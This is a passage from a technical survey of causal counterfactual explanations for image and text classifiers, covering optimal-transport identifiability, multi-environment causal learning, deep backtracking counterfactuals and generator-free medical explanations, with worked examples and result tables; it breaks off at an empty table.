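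The latent state also contains errors from the inversion. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, compared the noise that diffusion models started from with the noise that DDIM inversion recovered from the generated images. In the original noise, which has no pattern, the strongest correlations between nearby pixels averaged about 0.04. In the recovered noise they ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 across seven models, and the outline of the object was sometimes visible. The recovered noise also varied too little in smooth areas such as sky, mostly because of errors in the first tenth of the inversion steps, and this weakened edits to those areas. Replacing the early inversion steps with random noise removed most of the pattern and improved the edits without making reconstruction worse.

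A visible outline in the supposed exogenous noise means that the noise still depends on what the picture shows. A Markovian SCM requires this noise to be independent of the attributes. If the attributes affect the outline, the noise violates this requirement, and an edit may carry traces of the old attributes into the new image.

Training can bring the generator closer to a causal mechanism. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues note that a generator with no input for an attribute cannot be run at that attribute's old and new values while the noise is held fixed. They add inputs for the relevant attributes and train small corrections to the existing weights. Causal-Adapter does something similar with its side network. The latent state is then part of an explicit model whose assumptions others can examine, although several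 such models may fit the data and produce different counterfactuals.

An edited image from a frozen generator can still help explain a classifier, because the classifier's scores for the original and edited scans can be compared whatever the latent state means. If independent measurements confirm that only the ventricles changed, the difference between the scores shows how the classifier responds to ventricle size in that scan. It does not show how the classifier would have scored this patient if the disease had progressed further, because that depends on which other features would also have changed.

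Even the narrower claim requires measuring how much of the requested change the edit produced. Suppose a dementia classifier's score rises in proportion to ventricle volume, and the full requested enlargement would raise it by 0.10. If each method produced the same average fraction of the change as in the ADNI experiment, the score would rise by 0.082 with inversion and by 0.047 with FlowEdit. Dividing each rise by that fraction would recover 0.10, but only because the response is proportional. A classifier that responds only above some threshold might show no change under FlowEdit, and an auditor who had not measured the ventricles would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores their size.

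## Conditions under which image counterfactuals are unique, 2025–2026

An invertible image mechanism can still allow more than one counterfactual, because a model can rotate the noise for some attribute values and still fit the data. When the mechanism outputs a single number, assuming that it increases with the noise makes the counterfactual unique, but image noise has no such ordering. In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, Fabio De Sousa Ribeiro, Ainkaran Santhirasekaram and Ben Glocker instead require each mechanism to be an optimal transport map, an assumption that also applies to images. They approximate this map by flow matching.

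### Flow matching

Flow matching is a way to train flow models, such as the ones that FlowEdit uses. Here time t runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), the reverse of the direction in FlowEdit's formulas. Each training example mixes an image x, which has attributes pa, with a random noise pattern u at a random time t:

x_t = (1 − t) · u + t · x

The network v learns to predict the direction x − u by minimising the average of

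‖v(x_t, t, pa) − (x − u)‖²

The trained model follows the predicted directions in small steps. To produce a counterfactual, it runs from image to noise with the old attributes, then back to an image with the new ones, as a diffusion model does. The two kinds of model are equivalent when the noise is Gaussian.

Cheng and Schwing (2025) explain in *The Curse of Conditions* that the learned paths bend, even though every training line is straight, because many lines pass through the same mixture and the network can only return their average direction. In one dimension the paths still keep all cases in order, but in many dimensions they can also swirl around one another, and a good fit to the data does not determine by how much.

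### Optimal transport

Optimal transport adds the rule that noise and images are paired to minimise the total squared distance between them. Suppose the noise values are 0 and 1 and the data values are 10 and 12. Pairing them in order gives squared distances of 100 and 121, or 221 in total. The crossed pairing gives 144 + 81 = 225, so the ordered pairing is optimal. For whole distributions, the optimal transport map T minimises the average of ‖u − T(u)‖² among all maps that turn the noise distribution into the data distribution.

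Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that if the noise has a density and both distributions have finite variances, exactly one such map exists. It is the gradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and it satisfies

⟨T(u₁) − T(u₂), u₁ − u₂⟩ ≥ 0

for any two noise patterns, where the brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In one dimension this means that T never decreases, so the inequality generalises monotonicity to vectors.

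The inequality alone does not make a mechanism unique. The earlier model that rotated the noise for face width and nose length in bearded faces also satisfies it if the angle is 30 degrees. Brenier's theorem excludes this model because this rotation is not the gradient of any function. For a gradient, the effect of the first noise value on the second output must equal the effect of the second noise value on the first output, but here the two effects are 0.5 and −0.5.

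Jean-David Benamou and Brenier later showed that, among all flows that turn the noise into the data, the one with the lowest average squared speed moves every noise pattern in a straight line, at constant speed, to its optimal transport partner. A flow model trained on the right pairs can therefore approximate the optimal transport map.

### What the identification result assumes

For every set of attributes, the noise distribution and the distribution of images with those attributes determine the map T(u; pa). The data supply the image distribution. Once the modeller has fixed the noise distribution, only one counterfactual is possible:

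x* = T(T⁻¹(x; pa); pa*)

This requires the following assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct, and the image noise is independent of the attributes.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the image.
- The noise distribution is fixed in advance. The main theorem uses a uniform distribution on the unit cube, though the paper allows others, such as a standard normal, if the transport map stays well behaved.
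- For given attributes, both the noise and the images have smooth densities that stay between two positive bounds on bounded, convex regions.
- The flow's velocity changes smoothly enough from place to place that exactly one path passes through each point.
- The true mechanism gives the same counterfactuals as the optimal transport map for squared distance. Without this, the answer is still unique but may be wrong.

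Real photographs do not satisfy the condition on densities. In a convex region, the average of any two possible images is also possible, so an equal blend of a 3 and a 7 would need at least some minimum density. The three researchers suggest adding a little noise to the images so that they have a density, and argue that the bounds are often stronger than necessary. Brenier's uniqueness result holds under weaker conditions, but the smooth inverse that abduction needs is harder to guarantee.

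Ordinary training does not ensure that a network meets the optimal transport requirement. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* describes the conditions as "demanding in practice" and points out that a modeller has to impose them during training. No later procedure can give the guarantee to a generator already trained for another purpose.

### Pairing noise with images

Researchers can't compute the optimal pairing for a whole image distribution, so they compute it for small batches. For example, they draw 64 noise patterns and 64 images, find the pairing with the lowest total squared distance, and train the flow on those pairs.

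If the images in a batch have different attributes, this procedure makes the noise depend on the attributes. Cheng and Schwing illustrate the problem with standard normal noise and two classes of data, centred on −2 and 2. The optimal pairing matches negative noise with the class at −2 and positive noise with the class at 2. The model is therefore never trained on negative noise for the class at 2, but when it later generates that class from random noise, half of the draws are negative.

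Abduction fails for the same reason. An average case from the class at −2 should have noise 0, but this model assigns it about −0.67, the median of the negative half. To predict what the case would have been in the other class, the model must use a noise value that never occurred with that class in training.

Cheng and Schwing's solution is to forbid pairings across classes. De Sousa Ribeiro and his co-authors do much the same by filling each batch with images that share one set of attributes and pairing the noise within that batch. The model then trains on the whole noise distribution for every set of attributes. For X-rays, they group similar ages together because hardly any two patients are exactly the same age. The width of the age groups made little difference to their results.

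### The ellipse experiment

To compare the method with known counterfactuals, the team adapted a simulation by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues. Two noise values, U₁ and U₂, set the shape of an ellipse, and an angle PA selects a point on it:

X₁ = U₁ · (2 + sin PA)

X₂ = U₂ · (2 + cos PA)

The model is given one point and its angle and has to predict where the point would have been at every other angle, which traces out the whole ellipse. The angle is random and independent of the noise, so the model is Markovian. The table gives the average percentage error.

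| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Earlier spline flow | 607% |
| Flow matching, random pairs | 2.30% |
| Flow matching, optimal transport pairs across all angles | 47.0% |
| Flow matching, optimal transport pairs at one angle at a time | 0.76% |

The earlier spline flow, an invertible network built from smooth curve segments, had reached an error of 1%, but only when a recorded common cause of the angle and the noise was available. Most of the drop from 607% to 0.76% came without optimal transport, since flow matching with random pairs already reached 2.30%. The drop therefore supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to. Optimal transport mattered much more when the model took only two steps from noise to data, because the paths it produced were nearly straight. It gave an error of 1.06%, compared with 33.6% for random pairs.

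Pairing across all angles produced very poor counterfactuals, but the composition and reversibility errors stayed low (0.06 and 0.35) because the flow was still invertible.

The experiment also measured the damage done by guidance. A guidance weight of only 1.25 raised the error from 0.76% to 9.8%.

The ellipse is a favourable case for the theory because its true mechanism multiplies each noise value by a positive number. Such a map is always the gradient of a convex function, so it is the optimal transport map from the true noise distribution to the data. The experiment shows that the method can recover a mechanism of this kind, but it does not test mechanisms that violate the theory's assumption.

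In another version, a hidden cause influences both the angle and the noise, and the angle affects the point only through a recorded intermediate variable (the front-door criterion). The paper proves that an invertible mechanism is then enough, without optimal transport. The errors were 1.67% with random pairs and 1.35% with optimal transport. The proof requires the noise distribution to vary in enough ways with the intervened variable, which must take at least one more value than the noise has dimensions. A yes-or-no attribute could not meet this condition for an image.

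### Chest X-rays

The team then trained flows on the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, again at 192 × 192 pixels. In their graph, sex, race, age and pleural effusion all affect the image, and age also affects the effusion. The table shows how well attribute predictors recovered the requested value of each changed attribute. The hierarchical autoencoder is the 2023 model with counterfactual fine-tuning, which the flows do not need.

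| Images | Race, AUC | Age, error in years | Disease, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 95.3% | 6.2 | 94.4% |
| Hierarchical autoencoder, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 6.6 | 98.2% |
| Flow, random pairs | 93.1% | 6.9 | 93.0% |
| Flow, optimal transport across attributes | 88.0% | 7.7 | 88.4% |
| Flow, optimal transport within attributes | 95.3% | 7.0 | 92.1% |

Pairing within attributes was clearly better than pairing across them, and for race it matched the score on real images. For disease, random pairs came closest to real images. The fine-tuned autoencoder exaggerated the disease, and the new method made it slightly too hard to recognise. The new method's age errors were larger than the autoencoder's after every type of intervention, including those that did not change age.

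Changing race affected the disease score less with the new flow than with the fine-tuned autoencoder, shifting it by 0.3 percentage points rather than 7.0. The version with soft labels had already reduced this shift to 0.1.

The researchers suggest that the weaker disease scores may be due to hidden confounding or to a poor approximation of optimal transport with batches of only 64 images. The second explanation is very plausible. Each X-ray has 36,864 pixels, and if the noise has one independent random number per pixel, the best of 64 noise patterns would have a correlation of only about 0.01 with a given X-ray, so choosing among them would hardly differ from pairing at random.

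The number of steps the flow needed also suggests that it was far from the optimal map. Along straight paths at constant speed, a single step would be exact. But with 50 steps, making a change and undoing it gave a pixel error of 20.6, compared with 2.9 for the autoencoder. A solver with adaptive step sizes reduced the error to 0.5, so the flow was invertible when solved carefully, but its paths still seem to have been strongly curved.

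Larger batches should help. *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching* (2026) describes small, fixed batches as increasingly restrictive for large image datasets, because each batch contains only a few of the possible pairings. Requiring equal attributes leaves even fewer. Cheng and Schwing therefore compute the pairing on a larger batch than the one used for each training step. But the X-ray results do not yet test the identification theorem, because the trained flow probably does not satisfy the theorem's main condition and the true counterfactuals are unknown.

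### Do counterfactuals keep cases in order?

The main theorem also states that the counterfactual map is strictly monotone. For any two different images x₁ and x₂ with the same attributes, their counterfactuals should satisfy

⟨x₁* − x₂*, x₁ − x₂⟩ > 0

The paper presents this as a guarantee against rank inversions between individuals, which would matter for fairness. A small counterexample shows that the inequality can fail even when all the assumptions hold.

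Let an image have two features, and let the noise be uniform on the unit square. The mechanism is A for the old attributes and B for the new ones:

A = [[1, 0], [0, 0.1]], B = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Both matrices are symmetric and stretch every direction by a positive amount, so each is an optimal transport map. The counterfactual map first undoes A and then applies B. If two cases differ by (1, −0.5), their counterfactuals differ by

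BA⁻¹ (1, −0.5) = (−3.5, −4.1)

The inner product of the two differences is negative (−3.5 + 2.05 = −1.45). The difference (1, −0.5) is too large for the data in this example, but a tenth of it fits. Cases with noise (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.7) have first features of 0.6 and 0.5, which the intervention changes to 0.78 and 1.13. A classifier that scores images by the first feature would rank the first case higher before the intervention and lower after it.

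The error arises because a product of two such matrices need not be monotone. A remark in the paper's appendix acknowledges this and notes that ordinary monotonicity is guaranteed if, for example, the two factors commute (their order does not matter). The ellipse mechanisms do commute, because they only rescale each coordinate. The proof of the theorem uses a different inner product, which weights differences by the derivative of the inverse map. In the example, this is the dot product of the counterfactual difference and the noise difference, A⁻¹(1, −0.5) = (1, −5), which gives −3.5 + 20.5 = 17, positive as the proof requires.

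The proof therefore establishes that counterfactuals keep their order relative to the inferred noise, which nobody observes. Their order on a visible feature may still change. The counterfactuals are unique regardless, because each map T is unique once the noise distribution is fixed.

### Different noise, different counterfactuals

The choice of noise distribution can change the counterfactual. Suppose two features of an image are normally distributed with mean 0. Without a certain attribute, they are independent and have variances of 4 and 1. With the attribute, each has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. For an image without the attribute whose features are (2, 0), the counterfactual is the values those features would have had with it.

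With standard normal noise, the optimal transport maps are

without the attribute: T₀(u) = (2u₁, u₂)

with the attribute: T₁(u) = (2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂)

Abduction gives u = (1, 0), and the counterfactual is (2, 1). Now suppose that the first noise value has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The optimal map without the attribute then leaves the noise unchanged, and the map with it is approximately

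T₁(u) = (1.07u₁ + 0.66u₂, 0.66u₁ + 1.81u₂)

The same image now has the counterfactual (2.14, 1.32). Both models fit the data exactly and use optimal transport, and they differ only in the scale of an unobservable noise value.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* acknowledges that the choice of noise distribution makes counterfactuals indeterminate, but argues that the choice is essentially arbitrary because an invertible map g connects any two suitable noise distributions. Relabelling the noise with g leaves the counterfactuals unchanged if the mechanism changes to compensate. However, the compensated mechanism is generally not the optimal transport map from the new noise, so requiring optimal transport selects a different mechanism. This problem does not arise in one dimension, because composing increasing functions gives another increasing function.

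The paper's experiment on noise distributions changed the noise that generated the ellipses to distributions with two or more peaks. This raised the error from 0.76% to 1.49% and 2.03%. With random pairs, the errors were 5.01% and 7.69%. These results show that complicated data are harder to fit, but they do not address the problem either. Measuring the dependence in the example above would require keeping the data fixed and giving the model different noise distributions.

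Dance and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Causal Inference with Cocycles*, model the counterfactual map directly, so they do not need to choose a noise distribution. For example, if Y is normal with mean βx, raising x by 1 shifts Y by β, and this shift is still correct if the noise is not normal. With their maps, changing an attribute from a to b and then to c must give the same result as changing it directly from a to c. They criticise earlier methods that fitted a separate optimal transport map for each intervention, because those maps may not meet this requirement.

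One approach to outcomes with several dimensions uses triangular maps, which process the features in a fixed order and keep each feature's rank among cases with the same values of the earlier features. The result depends on the order but not on the noise distribution. The table gives four answers for the image with features (2, 0).

| Rule for choosing the mechanism | Features with the attribute |
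|---|---|
| Optimal transport, standard normal noise | (2.00, 1.00) |
| Optimal transport, first noise value rescaled | (2.14, 1.32) |
| Triangular map, first feature first | (2.24, 1.79) |
| Triangular map, second feature first | (1.34, 0.00) |

Each rule gives a unique counterfactual, and all four models fit the same data. If a classifier labels an image positive when the second feature exceeds 1.2, changing the attribute would change this image's label under the second and third rules but not under the others. For a photograph, the triangular approach would also require ordering thousands of pixels, with no obvious reason to prefer one order over another.

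### Why would nature use an optimal transport map?

No known real-world process generates faces or X-rays by minimising the squared distance between their pixels and an unobserved noise pattern. The three researchers justify the assumption as a way to preserve ranks and add that its suitability depends on the application.

Preserving order is reasonable when an attribute strengthens or weakens each feature without changing which cases have more of it, as in the ellipse. It is harder to defend for pixels. If an intervention moves a thin line a few pixels to the side, the new line may not overlap the old one. The squared pixel distance is then large and hardly depends on how far the line moved.

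The method fails, for example, on pictures from a camera that can mirror them. Suppose the attribute records whether mirroring is on, and every scene is exactly as common as its mirror image. Pictures then have the same distribution with mirroring on or off, so the optimal transport map is the same for both settings. The method therefore predicts that switching mirroring on would have left a photograph unchanged, even though it would have reversed the picture. More data would not reveal the error, because the model already fits both distributions perfectly.

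### Data from several environments

Another approach is to collect data from different settings. For example, hospitals may treat different populations while a disease affects the body the same way in each. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, call the datasets from such settings environments. They assume that the structural functions are identical in every environment and only the distributions of the noise terms change.

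If X = S₁ and Y = 0.5X + S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are Gaussian noise, data from one environment are not enough to identify which variable is the cause. Suppose there are three environments, in which the variances of S₁ and S₂ are (1, 1), (1/2, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/2). Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.5 in all three. Regressing X on Y gives slopes of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.29, so only the regression in the causal direction is stable across environments.

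Their theorem extends this idea to nonlinear equations without additive noise. One base environment and two others are enough to determine the causal graph, however many variables it contains. The proof compares the log-densities of the data in different environments. The structural functions contribute the same term to each log-density, so that term disappears when one is subtracted from another. For a variable X_i with no effects of its own, the derivative of the difference with respect to X_i is

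Δ_e = (∂s_i/∂x_i) · d/ds_i [log p₀(s_i) − log p_e(s_i)]

where s_i is its noise, p₀ is the noise density in the base environment and p_e is the density in environment e. The first factor is the same for both comparisons, so it cancels in the ratio Δ₁/Δ₂. The ratio then depends only on s_i, which makes it independent of all the other variables. For a variable that affects others, the ratio also contains their noise, and the independence fails. One can therefore find a variable without effects, remove it and repeat the procedure until the causal order is complete.

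Montagna and Locatello then prove that the structural functions are also determined, up to a separate relabelling of each noise term. Such relabellings do not affect counterfactuals, so the counterfactuals are unique too. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The graph has no cycles, and there are no hidden common causes or selection effects.
- Each variable has one continuous noise term, and the map from all the noise terms to all the variables is smooth with a smooth inverse.
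- The possible noise values form a connected region, without separate islands.
- Variables are independent only when the graph implies it, including the ratios used in the proof.
- Every noise distribution changes between environments, and the changes differ enough to be informative.

The proof uses the different environments only to find the causal order. Once the order is known, the proof for the structural functions uses the familiar argument for increasing functions of one noise value. Connectedness prevents a function from increasing with the noise for some parent values and decreasing for others, because its slope would have to pass through zero in between. This argument does not apply to a yes-or-no attribute such as a beard, which has no values in between.

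The theorem also allows only one noise value per variable, so it does not cover an image mechanism with thousands of noise values. Each pixel would have to be a separate variable with a place in a causal order. If the graph is already known, as most image methods assume, the extra environments add nothing to this proof.

Multiple environments could still help with images in another way. Suppose face width and nose length have equal variances in one environment, but width varies more in another. A model that swaps the two for bearded faces would fit the first environment but not the second. The environment label then serves as a recorded common cause, as in the earlier theorem for bijective mechanisms. But that theorem would require 36,865 environments for the 192 × 192 X-rays.

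Montagna and Locatello tested only how well their method recovers the causal order, not any counterfactuals. They used simulated data with 3 to 20 variables, Gaussian noise and 3,000 cases per environment. On a scale where 0 is a correct order and random guessing gives about 0.5, their error was about 0.1 with 3 variables and 0.3 with 20. Four methods that use a single dataset, including LiNGAM, did no better than guessing, as expected for linear equations with Gaussian noise. Five or seven environments gave no clear improvement over three. The researchers acknowledge that requiring every noise distribution to change may be unrealistic for large graphs.

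## Other ways to build and check counterfactual explanations, 2022–2026

A causal counterfactual starts from a chosen change, such as a thicker stroke, and ends with the classifier's new output. People who want a decision explained often start from the output. For example, they ask how a digit that was not labeled "bold" would have differed if it had been. If the classifier is the last equation of the SCM, intervening on its output cannot answer this question, because the intervention replaces the classifier with a constant and leaves the image unchanged.

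### Keeping the equations and changing the noise

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalized another way to interpret counterfactuals. Backtracking keeps every equation and changes the noise values to ones that would have produced the hypothetical fact, whereas an intervention keeps the noise of the observed case and overrides an equation.

Pearl's example of a firing squad illustrates the difference between interventional and backtracking counterfactuals. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. What would have happened if A had not shot? Under an intervention, only A's behaviour changes, so B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. Under backtracking, the riflemen always obey the captain and the captain always obeys the court, so if A did not shoot, the court cannot have ordered the execution,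 and the prisoner is alive. Psychologists have found that people use both readings and backtrack more when asked about the causes of the hypothetical fact than about its effects.

Suppose the digit with thickness 2, intensity 25 and u = 5 had had an intensity of 35. Under do(intensity = 35), the thickness stays at 2, because overriding an effect doesn't change its cause. Backtracking instead requires

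10 × thickness + u = 35

This has infinitely many solutions, including thickness 3 with u = 5 and thickness 2 with u = 15. To choose among them, the modeller has to specify how plausible each change in the noise is. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this with a *backtracking conditional*, which assigns each original noise value a probability distribution over new values. The distribution usually favours values close to the original.

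Suppose thickness has a standard deviation of 1 across digits and u has a standard deviation of 5. Minimising the sum of the squared changes, each measured in standard deviations, gives thickness 2.8 and u = 7. Most of the change in intensity comes from thickness because one standard deviation of thickness moves the intensity by 10, while one standard deviation of u moves it by 5.

If the hypothetical fact is a thickness of 3, the two readings agree. Thickness has no causes in this model, so only its own noise can account for the change. The closest solution leaves u at 5, and the intensity rises to 35. Backtracking can also fail to give an answer. If one equation is Y = X, no noise values make Y differ from X, although an intervention can always set Y to a different value.

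Von Kügelgen and colleagues expect backtracking counterfactuals to be easier to determine from data than interventional ones, because backtracking depends only on how the noise maps to the observed variables. If this map is the same, a model in which X causes Y gives the same backtracking answers as one in which Y causes X. But learned image models do not uniquely determine the map. The face generator that turns wide faces narrow when it adds a moustache would make the same error under backtracking if moustaches had no causes in its graph.

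Backtracking counterfactuals also depend on how the noise values are labelled. Relabelling them and adjusting the equations to match leaves an interventional counterfactual unchanged, but it alters the distances that backtracking uses to find the closest solution. Measuring both changes in raw units instead of standard deviations moves the closest solution for the digit from thickness 2.8 to 2.99.

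### Deep backtracking

Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues applied this reading to images in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*. Their method, DeepBC, uses a learned SCM like DeepSCM's. Let F be the function that runs the whole model from noise to observed variables. DeepBC then takes four steps:

1. Run the model backwards to recover the noise of the observed case, u = F⁻¹(x).
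2. Choose the variables S that should differ and their new values x*_S.
3. Search for noise values u′ that give those variables their new values while staying close to u.
4. Run the model forwards with u′ to get the new attributes and image.

The search minimises

Σ w_i · ‖u′_i − u_i‖² + λ · ‖F_S(u′) − x*_S‖²

where F_S is the part of F that computes the variables in S. The first term keeps the noise close to its old values, and a large weight w_i marks a noise term as stable. The second term enforces the request, with λ set to 1,000 in the experiments. DeepBC replaces F_S by a straight-line approximation around the current noise, solves that simpler problem exactly and repeats, which usually takes about five rounds. Another version adds random steps to the search and returns a range of plausible counterfactuals. A sparse version limits how many noise terms may change.

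On Morpho-MNIST, requests for brighter digits also produced thicker strokes, so the results resembled digits in the dataset. Interventions on intensity produced bright, thin digits, which are rare in the dataset. Kladny and colleagues consider this a weakness of interventions when the aim is to understand the causal relationships in the data. But the bright, thin digits are the relevant ones for an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier responds to brightness alone.

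They also trained a model with the arrow between thickness and intensity reversed. This model produced different counterfactuals for a change in thickness, and they varied with the chosen distance, which should not happen when thickness has no causes. DeepBC therefore needs a correct graph, as interventional methods do.

In an experiment on CelebA, Kladny and colleagues asked for a beard on a photograph of an elderly woman and allowed at most two noise terms to change. DeepBC changed her gender and kept her age, because that is the easiest way to produce a beard in the learned model, whereas an intervention would add the beard and leave her a woman. Baldness also increased, although the noise term for baldness stayed the same, because the model's equations make older men more likely to be bald. A search over the attributes without a causal model also changed her gender but left baldness unchanged.

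The attributes in this experiment are scores from classifiers trained on CelebA's labels, because the search requires continuous values. Errors in those labels, which are common in the beard labels, therefore carry over into the causal model.

### What would have led to another prediction?

DeepBC can explain a classifier C if the SCM includes the prediction ŷ = C(x) as its last equation. This equation has no noise, so a different prediction requires different noise values for the image or its attributes.

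For the classifier that labels a digit "bold" when its intensity exceeds 30, the closest solution has thickness 2.4 and an intensity just over 30. This digit would most easily have been bold if it had been somewhat thicker and therefore brighter. Wachter and colleagues' search would leave the thickness at 2.

Their search is a special case of backtracking. If the SCM has only an image and a prediction, DeepBC finds the closest latent code whose image gets the requested label. If each pixel is also its own noise term, the distance between codes is a distance between images, as in an ordinary pixel search.

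Kladny and colleagues distinguish the classifier's prediction from the true label. In a model of a disease, the disease is a cause of the scan, so backtracking from "diseased" shows what this patient's scan would have looked like with the disease. In a model of a classifier, the scan is a cause of the prediction, so backtracking shows what would have made the classifier predict disease. The two resulting scans can differ when the classifier relies on something other than the disease.

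The weights matter more when DeepBC is used to explain a classifier. Its image code for faces has 512 numbers, and small changes to many of them may change the classifier's output without visibly changing any labelled attribute. A larger weight on the image code shifts the change to the attributes, but which attributes the explanation identifies then depends partly on the weight.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for understanding or contesting a decision, and interventions for advice on how to change it. Someone who raises their income to get a loan overrides the usual causes of their income, so advising them requires predicting the effects of that change.

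DeepBC also requires invertible mechanisms. *Transporting the Past* (2026) uses optimal transport to extend backtracking to mechanisms without an inverse, where one observation corresponds to a distribution of possible noise values.

### Limiting which noise may change

Full backtracking allows every noise term to change, including terms irrelevant to the question. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026) lets the modeller choose a *scope*, the set of noise terms that may differ from their observed values, and fixes the rest. DeepBC's sparse version limits the number of changes but not which terms they affect.

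They compare scopes on a model from von Kügelgen and colleagues:

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z

The observed case has X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so its noise values are 1, 1 and −1. The question is what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3. The averages in the table assume that U_X and U_Y are equally free to change.

| What may change | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for Y, by intervention | 1 | 3 |
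| U_Y | 1 | 3 |
| U_X | 2 | 4 |
| U_X and U_Y | 1.5 on average | 3.5 on average |
| All three noise terms | 1.5 on average | 3.5 on average, more spread out |
| U_Z | no solution | no solution |

If only Y's own noise can change, the result is the same as the interventional answer. Letting U_Z change as well only makes Z less certain, because U_Z has no effect on Y.

De Aguas and Jullum also explained a random forest that predicts high or low income on the Adult census data. They took 200 people with a low prediction and drew new noise values in three ways: for education alone, for the classifier's four inputs (education, type of employer, weekly hours and occupation), and for all variables. A parameter ρ set how closely the new noise followed the old, from independent draws at 0 to identical values at 1.

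When only education's noise term could vary and ρ = 0, nearly all draws that led to a high prediction had more education. About 77% also had longer hours and 63% a different occupation. These two features changed even though their own noise terms were fixed, because education affects both through the equations.

The average chance of a high prediction was between 7.6% and 8.9% across the three scopes at ρ = 0, and between 3.2% and 5.1% at ρ = 0.9. The choice of ρ thus mattered more than the choice of scope. Data cannot determine ρ, because nobody observes the same person's noise in two worlds. De Aguas and Jullum recommend reporting results for several values of ρ.

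### A generator as a second black box

Interventional and backtracking counterfactuals for images both need a learned generator. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, David Kelly, Tom Yaacov and colleagues argue against this because a GAN or diffusion model explains one black box with another. Suppose a generator edits a scan and the classifier's label changes from "healthy" to "tumour". The edit may show what the classifier relies on, but it may also show what the generator usually adds to such scans. For example, if the generator raises the contrast whenever it draws a tumour, nobody can tell from the picture whether the tumour or the contrast flipped the label.

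Their method, from September 2026, uses no generator. It first finds which pixels matter in images that the classifier labels as diseased. A tool called ReX covers parts of such an image with a constant value, checks whether the label stays the same, and divides the important parts further. The result is a small set of pixels sufficient for the label. A stricter version, the *complete explanation*, also requires that covering these pixels in the full image changes the label.

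To explain why the classifier labelled another image healthy, the method then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased image closest to it in pixel distance, and look up the important pixels of that image.
2. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the location of those pixels.
3. Move the values inside the rectangle step by step towards the values of the important pixels, and run the classifier after each step.
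4. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges and stop.

The procedure involves no randomness or extra training, and a clinician can choose where to place the rectangle to test a particular part of the image.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 pictures of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled healthy or benign. They compared it with a GAN and a diffusion model, and counted a result as a success if it flipped the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. With complete explanations, the new method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin pictures within 0.48. It did better than both generators at small distances, but with a looser limit the generators flipped more of the skin pictures, often by changing most of the image.

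The GAN's results support the objection. Its edited images resembled one another far more than the originals did, which suggests that it edited every patient's scan in much the same way. Such images show more about the GAN than about how the classifier treats any one scan.

The success rates are weaker evidence because they favor small changes, which only the new method searches for. Neither generator was part of a causal model with separate attributes, so the test doesn't cover methods such as DeepSCM. The new method can also miss a smaller change somewhere else, because it takes the pixel values and the default location from another patient's image. ReX's choice of pixels also depends on how the classifier responds to partly covered images, which the classifier never receives in practice.

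A small change to an image can flip a classifier's label without producing an image that could occur in reality. Suppose that brightening a small rectangle in a scan changes the label from "healthy" to "tumour". This shows that the classifier can mistake a bright patch for a tumour. But a real tumour might also displace the tissue around it, and the brightened scan does not show how the classifier would respond to that. Kelly and colleagues regard a medically meaningless change that flips the label as the kind of fault an audit should find, and they do not aim to simulate plausible disease.

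The two approaches therefore suit different questions. Finding a classifier's weak points near a given image requires only the classifier, and a generator that draws only realistic scans may never produce the bright patch. Predicting what the classifier would output if this patient had a tumour or were older requires a model of how the tumour or ageing would change the scan. Leaving out the generator avoids its errors but makes this prediction impossible.

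### Testing explanations against a declared causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) write their own causal model to test explanations of text classifiers against known counterfactuals. They first draw values for concepts such as age, race and education from equations with random noise. They then draw a *persona*, which contains some personal details, and a *template*, which sets the structure of the text. The language model GPT-4o turns the concept values, persona and template into a text of about 300 words.

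To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute its effects with the same noise and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. In the dataset about nurses, for instance, age and length of service each have three levels, numbered 0 to 2, and

length of service = 0.8 × age + noise, rounded to a level

A nurse with age level 0 and noise 0.3 has service level 0. At age level 2, the same noise gives 1.9, which rounds to level 2, so the new text describes an older nurse with longer service.

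GPT-4o always picks the most likely next word. If it sampled words instead, the two texts could also differ because of random choices that nobody can hold fixed. The reference effect of the change is the classifier's output on the new text minus its output on the old one. This is a single-text version of the causal concept effect, and it includes effects through other concepts.

| Dataset | Texts | What the classifier predicts | Pairs |
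|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | The applicant's quality | 998 |

In the disease dataset, the predicted label is a cause of the symptoms in the text, while in the other two datasets it is an effect of the concepts.

Toker and colleagues use two measures. *Error distance* is the average of three distances between the estimated effect and the reference effect, and 0 is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* checks, for each class, whether the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text raises the class's score more. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores roughly 0.5.

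The researchers tested eight methods on five classifiers, three fine-tuned on the generated texts and two general language models (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o). One method uses another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit the text. Five matching methods find otherwise similar texts that have the new concept value and compare the classifier's outputs. LEACE erases a concept from the classifier's internal activations. ConceptShap ranks concepts over a whole dataset, so it doesn't score single texts.

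| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
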